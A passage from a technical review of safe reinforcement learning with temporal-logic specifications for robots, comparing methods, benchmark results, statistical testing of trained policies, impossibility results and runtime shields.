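where $\gamma_c$ rises towards 1 during training. If the present margin is 0.5 but the next state leads to −0.1, the target with $\gamma_c=0.99$ is −0.094. The agent considers only actions for which $Q_c$ is positive and picks the one with the highest expected reward. There is no multiplier or penalty weight to tune.

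This constraint applies to an average, although Manganaris and colleagues describe it as a hard safety constraint. If an action leads to a lowest margin of 0.5 on 90% of runs and −1 on the rest, its expected value is 0.35, and the agent may choose it despite a 10% risk of violation. The constraint is strict only when the outcome of an action is certain. The algorithm's convergence proof assumes finitely many states and actions.

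The experiments used a moving point, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot, with 5 million training steps and five seeds. The Logical Options Framework trains a separate policy for each goal and subtracts 1,000 for every unsafe step. The reward-machine method replays steps from other automaton states, much as LCER does, adds shaping and ends a run at the first violation. The table averages success rates over the three robots:

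| Task | Automaton Constrained Q-Learning | Logical Options Framework | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals in order | 94% | 96% | 0.4% |
| Two goals in any order | 97% | 90% | 21% |
| One goal, avoid a region | 93% | 8% | 3% |
| Avoid a region until the first goal, then a second goal | 82% | 0% | 1% |
| Repeat two goals, always avoid a region | 74% | 0% | 0% |

The Logical Options Framework reached goals in order as well as the new method did. It failed on the safety constraints because its fixed penalty did not keep the robots out of the forbidden region. The new method was not always reliable either. On the fourth task, the moving point succeeded on 60% of runs with a standard deviation of 55 points, as would happen if three seeds always succeeded and two never did. On the repeating task, a run counted as a success if it completed only one loop without a violation.

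Manganaris and colleagues then removed one component at a time. Without hindsight replay, average success on the first four tasks fell from 91.5% to 12.9%. When they replaced the lowest margin with a discounted sum of costs, success on the tasks with safety constraints fell from 75.4% to 4.6%, even with the best of four cost limits. This is strong evidence that both components help, although a learned multiplier might have used the sum of costs better than a fixed limit on each action did.

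Another policy was trained to control a six-joint arm that had to reach three points in a cabinet without touching its wall or table. The policy succeeded on all 16 simulated runs and then worked on the real arm, whose surroundings matched the simulation exactly.

The method needs a deterministic Büchi automaton, so it cannot express "eventually stay in A forever". Its only reward comes from the automaton's accepting states, so it does not account for fuel use. For the patrol robot, a designer would have to add a fuel term and again decide how to weigh it.

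### Specifications the agent has not seen

All of these agents except Cloete and colleagues' learn one specification at a time, and a new formula means new training. Other methods train a single policy on many formulas and hope that it will follow new ones. Guo, Işık and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRLBench*, compared five of them on a letter grid, a navigation task with coloured zones and a robot arm. The table gives success rates on formulas like those in training, followed by rates on more complex ones that were not:

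| Method | Letter grid | Zones | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 59% → 1% | 58% → 4% | 37% → 0% |
| GCRL-LTL | 76% → 66% | 85% → 63% | 90% → 82% |
| RAD-embeddings | 91% → 79% | 92% → 69% | 96% → 75% |
| DeepLTL | 83% → 70% | 84% → 71% | 98% → 95% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% → 94% | 98% → 96% | 100% → 100% |

The policy's input seems to matter most. LTL2Action failed almost completely. It encodes the whole remaining formula, so an unfamiliar formula gives the policy an unfamiliar input. GenZ-LTL, which comes from the same research group as the benchmark, gives the policy only the current subgoal and what to avoid on the way, so a long new formula becomes a series of familiar steps. Automaton Constrained Q-Learning uses a similar decomposition, but the benchmark did not include it or CyclER.

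GenZ-LTL is also the only one of the five that models safety as an explicit constraint. On tasks without an end, where the agent had to keep returning to several letters and never touch others, GCRL-LTL broke the safety rule in 56% of runs, DeepLTL in 37% and GenZ-LTL in 3%. GCRL-LTL and DeepLTL use a threshold to rule out risky actions, and Guo and colleagues point out that a suitable threshold can vary between specifications.

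Even GenZ-LTL succeeded less often on the letter grid as the formulas required it to avoid more regions. When Guo and colleagues used policies trained for one robot to control several robots under a joint specification, GenZ-LTL's success rate was between 69% and 80%. The benchmark sets its default reward to zero and measures only satisfaction, violations and speed, so it doesn't test whether a policy that follows unfamiliar formulas would still do so if it also had to save fuel.

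## Checking whether a trained policy meets the requirement

When constrained training ends with the constraint satisfied at a threshold of 0.95, the result supports at most the claims that roughly 95% of runs succeeded on average during training and that the final policy succeeds with probability of at least roughly 0.95. It does not show that every future run will succeed.

The success rate averaged over training can meet the requirement even when the final policy does not. In the earlier example with policies A and B, the success rate averaged the required 80%, but if training had stopped on A, the robot would fail on half its runs.

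The optimiser also permits violations while the multiplier is still adjusting. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that multiplier methods therefore cannot provably guarantee safety at any given time. Even the final policy may fall slightly short of the requirement. Kalagarla and colleagues, for example, measured 0.897 against a threshold of 0.9. The PPO-LTL convergence theorem doesn't show that the policy meets its budget.

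A claim that every run satisfies the specification is much stronger than a claim about the probability of success. A robot that succeeds with probability 0.95 still fails about 50 times in 1,000 runs, and if its wheels can slip at any moment, there may be no policy that always succeeds. Manganaris and colleagues describe model checking, which can confirm a claim about every run by exploring every possible execution of a discrete model. The result holds for the model, which may differ from the robot. A weaker method, falsification, searches for a run that violates the specification, so it can disprove the claim but not prove it.

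### Testing the final policy on fresh runs

The most direct evidence about a final policy is a batch of new runs. If its true satisfaction probability is $q$, it succeeds on all of $N$ independent runs with probability $q^N$. A policy with $q=0.97$ would manage 100 successes in a row slightly less than 5% of the time. After 100 successes in 100 runs, the 95% lower bound on $q$ is therefore about 0.97. In general, with no failures, it is

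$$q_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/N}.$$

This is the one-sided form of the Clopper-Pearson interval, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use to estimate transition probabilities. The same method gives the number of runs needed when a few fail:

| Lower bound to establish | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 59 runs | 93 runs | 124 runs |
| 0.99 | 299 runs | 473 runs | 628 runs |

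A short test often rejects a good policy. Patrol policy Y satisfies the requirement with probability 0.97, but has only a 17% chance of completing 59 runs without a failure. To have an 80% chance of showing that Y exceeds 0.95, the tester needs roughly 650 runs and a test that allows some failures.

The calculation assumes that the policy no longer changes, that the starting states are typical of real use, and that the tester fixes the number of runs in advance. It also assumes that the runs were not used to choose the policy. Suppose training saves 20 versions, each with a true satisfaction probability of 0.95, and the designer tests each on 59 runs. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one version has no failures is 63%. Choosing that version and reporting its perfect score would overstate its reliability, so the chosen version needs a new test.

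### When the environment changes

A test result applies only to the environment in which the policy was tested. If 5% of real patrols take place on ice and the tests included none, a lower bound of 0.99 from the tests falls to $0.95\times0.99=0.94$ for all patrols, because the policy might fail on every icy run.

Small differences between simulation and reality can also accumulate. Suppose a robot never slips in simulation, but in reality has a 1 in 10,000 chance of slipping into region C at each step. Over 1,000 steps, its probability of staying out of C falls from 1 to 0.90. Over an infinite run, it falls to 0. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example, in which an arbitrarily small change in transition probabilities turns an optimal policy into one that always fails.

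If a change in the environment alters the probability of any set of next states by at most $d$, the satisfaction probability over a run of $T$ steps changes by at most $Td$. In the slipping example this bound is 0.1, close to the actual loss. A designer who doesn't know $d$ needs test runs in the new environment.

### Why infinite-horizon formulas allow no general guarantee

The usual standard for a learning guarantee is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm must output a policy whose satisfaction probability is within $\epsilon$ of the best. The number of samples it needs may depend on $\epsilon$, $\delta$ and the number of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

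*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula is learnable to this standard in every environment only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. This is true of "A holds for the next two steps", but not of "eventually A", "never C" or the endless patrol. Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety formulas such as "never C".

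The example that Yang and colleagues use is easy to picture as two stiff doors. The robot must eventually reach a room behind one of them, and the other leads to a room with no exit. Each push opens the chosen door with probability $p$. Pushing the correct door until it opens succeeds with probability 1, however small $p$ is. But until a door has opened, the robot has no information about which one is correct and can only guess. The chance that $N$ pushes open nothing is $(1-p)^N$, so choosing correctly with probability at least $1-\delta$ requires

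$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

With $\delta=0.1$, this is 161 pushes for $p=0.01$, 1,609 for $p=0.001$ and about 1.6 million for $p=0.000001$. Because $p$ is unknown, no fixed number of pushes is enough. When Yang and colleagues ran existing LTL algorithms in this environment, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose as $p$ fell.

A deadline removes the difficulty. If the robot has only 100 pushes and $p$ is one in a million, even the best policy succeeds with probability of about 0.0001, so choosing the wrong door barely lowers the probability of success. The impossibility result therefore doesn't apply to bounded STL formulas, including those of Kalagarla and colleagues.

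Extra knowledge about the environment can also restore guarantees for infinite runs. If the designer knows that every possible transition has probability at least 0.001, the number of pushes needed in the door problem is known. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) lists other quantities that serve the same purpose, such as the mixing time, which measures how quickly the environment settles into its long-run behaviour. Alur and colleagues cite an algorithm that needs only information about which transitions are possible. Without such knowledge, an algorithm can still return a policy with an estimate of its own error, but Yang and colleagues note that this estimate may be 1, which gives no information.

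### Convergence without a finishing time

Recent work proves that an algorithm can still eventually find the best policy for reachability, the requirement to reach a set of target states. This matters for LTL because an agent can satisfy an LTL formula by first reaching states in the product of the environment and the automaton from which it can succeed with certainty.

Palasamudram and colleagues' algorithm uses a guess in place of the unknown smallest transition probability. At stage $k$, it assumes that every possible transition has probability at least $1/2^k$ and gathers enough runs to keep the error within $1/2^k$, with a failure probability of at most $1/2^k$. Eventually the guess is small enough to be true, and the allowed error is smaller than the gap between the best deterministic policy and the next best, so any policy within that error is optimal. The failure probabilities have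 a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail and the algorithm eventually outputs only optimal policies.

The learner cannot detect when it has reached that stage. On nine standard benchmarks, policy quality stopped changing at a median of stage 2. On the one benchmark plotted in detail, the algorithm found an optimal policy long before it could show that the policy was good, because its upper and lower bounds on the success probability began to converge only around stage 16.

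This algorithm stores estimates of the transition probabilities, so it is not model-free. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, October 2026) gave the first model-free algorithm with a convergence guarantee for reachability. The algorithm is Q-learning without discounting. The value of a target state stays at 1, the value of every other terminal state stays at 0, and each other estimate moves towards the highest estimate at the next state. The convergence proof for discounted Q-learning relies on the discount factor to shrink errors. Chang and Bansal's proof uses the expected time until the run ends instead.

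The proof covers finite environments in which every run eventually ends, whatever the agent does. If a robot could wait in a corridor indefinitely, the value of waiting would equal the corridor's own value, so a wrong estimate could persist. Merging each set of states in which the agent can stay forever into a single state removes the problem, but this requires knowing which transitions are possible. The theorem gives no bound on the number of samples needed to learn a good enough policy, so the final policy still needs a test.

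### Keeping the threshold during learning

In Lin and colleagues' method, the agent uses a coin toss to choose between a fixed policy and a reward policy. This keeps the satisfaction probability at $p$ or above, with high confidence, from the first training run. The guarantee is for the probability before the toss, so it no longer applies to a run once the agent has chosen the reward policy.

The fixed policy must already reach $p$ from every starting state, and the designer can check this before the robot moves. Lin and colleagues calculate a lower bound by working backwards from the deadline, assuming at each step the least favourable transition probabilities consistent with what the designer knows. For a pickup and delivery task with 17 steps left, this gave 0.798 from the base, whereas a simpler formula gave 0.359. With a threshold of 0.75, only the first bound would justify starting.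 On their larger test problems, the first bound took between 8 and 35 seconds to calculate, while the formula took at most about a quarter of a second.

The guarantee also allows some deadlines to be missed. A late pickup still counts as a success if a faster delivery keeps the whole mission within its time limit. This is a weaker requirement than the original formula if each deadline matters by itself.

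### A shield based on conformal prediction

A shield is a program that checks a policy's actions while the machine is running and blocks or replaces those that threaten the specification. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* presents one for the throttle of a simulated F-16. The aircraft's airspeed must stay within 5% of a target during the last 10 seconds of a 60-second run. The shield works as follows:

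1. Before use, fit a linear formula that predicts the next airspeed, and measure its errors on separate data from normal conditions.
2. Set a margin that is at least as large as 70% of those errors. This is the conformal prediction step.
3. During a run, predict the airspeed six steps ahead for each throttle setting within reach, and find the lowest robustness that the margin allows.
4. Use a setting that keeps this worst case positive, if there is one. Otherwise, use the setting with the highest worst case.

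The researchers trained one PPO policy under normal conditions and tested it without retraining, with 20 runs per entry in this table:

| Scenario | Tolerance and final period | No shield | Rule-based shield | Conformal shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5%, 10 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mild disturbance | 4%, 8 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate disturbance | 3%, 6 s | 90% | 95% | 100% |
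| Strong disturbance | 2%, 5 s | 60% | 75% | 95% |

The tolerance shrank as the disturbances grew, so the fall to 60% does not measure the effect of the disturbances alone. In the strongest scenario, the conformal shield's advantage over no shield is unlikely to be due to chance. Its advantage over the rule-based shield is four runs out of 20, which chance could easily produce. The rule-based shield is also a weak baseline, because it only limits how fast the throttle can change and never evaluates the formula.

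Conformal prediction guarantees much less here than the "strong probabilistic safety guarantee" the paper describes. The 70% figure applies to a single prediction one step ahead. If errors were independent, all six steps of a forecast would stay within the margin only 12% of the time. The guarantee also assumes that conditions match those in the calibration data. A larger margin can compensate for a shift in conditions if the designer knows a bound on the shift, but the paper treats this adjustment as optional. The 95% success rate is therefore a test result, from 19 successes in 20 runs, and it supports a lower bound of about 0.78 on the true rate.

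### A shield that allows for uncertain probabilities

The shield that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues built has a guarantee for the whole run. They first sample every action in every state of a simulator and calculate an interval for each transition probability. With 95% confidence, all the intervals contain the true values. The shield gives the agent a budget for the probability of violating the specification, and permits only choices that keep the expected budget within its limit under the worst probabilities in the intervals.

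Suppose the remaining budget is 0.05, and an action leads either to a corridor or to a ledge. In the worst case, the best continuation violates the specification with probability 0.01 from the corridor and 0.2 from the ledge. If the samples show that the chance of reaching the ledge is at most 0.15, the worst-case violation probability is

$$0.85\times0.01+0.15\times0.2=0.0385,$$

and the shield allows the action. With fewer samples, the upper limit might be 0.25. The result is then 0.0575, so the agent can take the action only if it randomises between it and a safer one.

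If the intervals are correct, every policy that the shield allows meets the threshold during training and afterwards. The proof covers safety formulas, which a finite run can violate, and requires a finite description of everything relevant to safety. The designer must also know which transitions are possible or the smallest transition probability, because no number of samples can rule out a transition that has not occurred. The method is therefore not model-free. The intervals account for limited sampling but not for differences between the simulator and the real machine.

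The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action, and the shield met its threshold wherever the researchers could build it. In one version of Pac-Man, the intervals from small samples were too wide to build a shield. Rewards were low with few samples and approached those of a shield with perfect knowledge as the number grew. A shield that used the estimated probabilities without intervals often missed the threshold at small and moderate sample sizes. Each evaluation used only 15 runs, and 15 successes would support a lower bound of only 0.82, so the main support for the method is the proof.

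### Wrong formulas and wrong labels

A correct optimiser, a careful test and a sound shield all work with the formula as the designer wrote it. The survey by Manganaris and colleagues contains an example of how easily a formula can go wrong. A robot must never enter a conference room while it is busy, and the condition appears without brackets, as $G\,C_{\text{busy}} \Rightarrow \neg C$. By the usual rules, "always" applies only to $C_{\text{busy}}$. The formula then means that if the room is busy forever, the robot must be outside it at the first step. A robot that starts elsewhere satisfies this whatever it does later. The intended formula is

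$$G\,(C_{\text{busy}} \Rightarrow \neg C).$$

A robot trained on the first version could have a perfect satisfaction rate and still interrupt meetings. A designer can catch such mistakes by evaluating the formula on a few short, hand-written runs, including some that should fail. Here, one run in which the robot enters the busy room at step 5 would be enough to reveal the mistake.

The labelling function can also be wrong, because on a real robot a label such as "the robot is in C" usually comes from a sensor or an image classifier. If labelling errors change the verdict on 3% of runs, the true satisfaction rate could be as low as 0.96 when the measured rate is 0.99. A detector that is wrong only once in 10,000 readings still makes at least one error in about 10% of runs of 1,000 steps, if its errors are independent. A false report of a visit to A also makes the policy's memory wrong, so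 the robot goes on to B too early.

Training can make these errors more frequent. If the detector misses one corner of C, a shortcut through that corner saves fuel without a recorded violation, so training steers the policy towards it. The detector's error rate on ordinary images then understates its error rate on the trained policy's runs. More test runs with the same detector would miss the same violations. The tester needs an independent measurement of where the robot went, such as from an overhead camera, on at least a sample of the runs.
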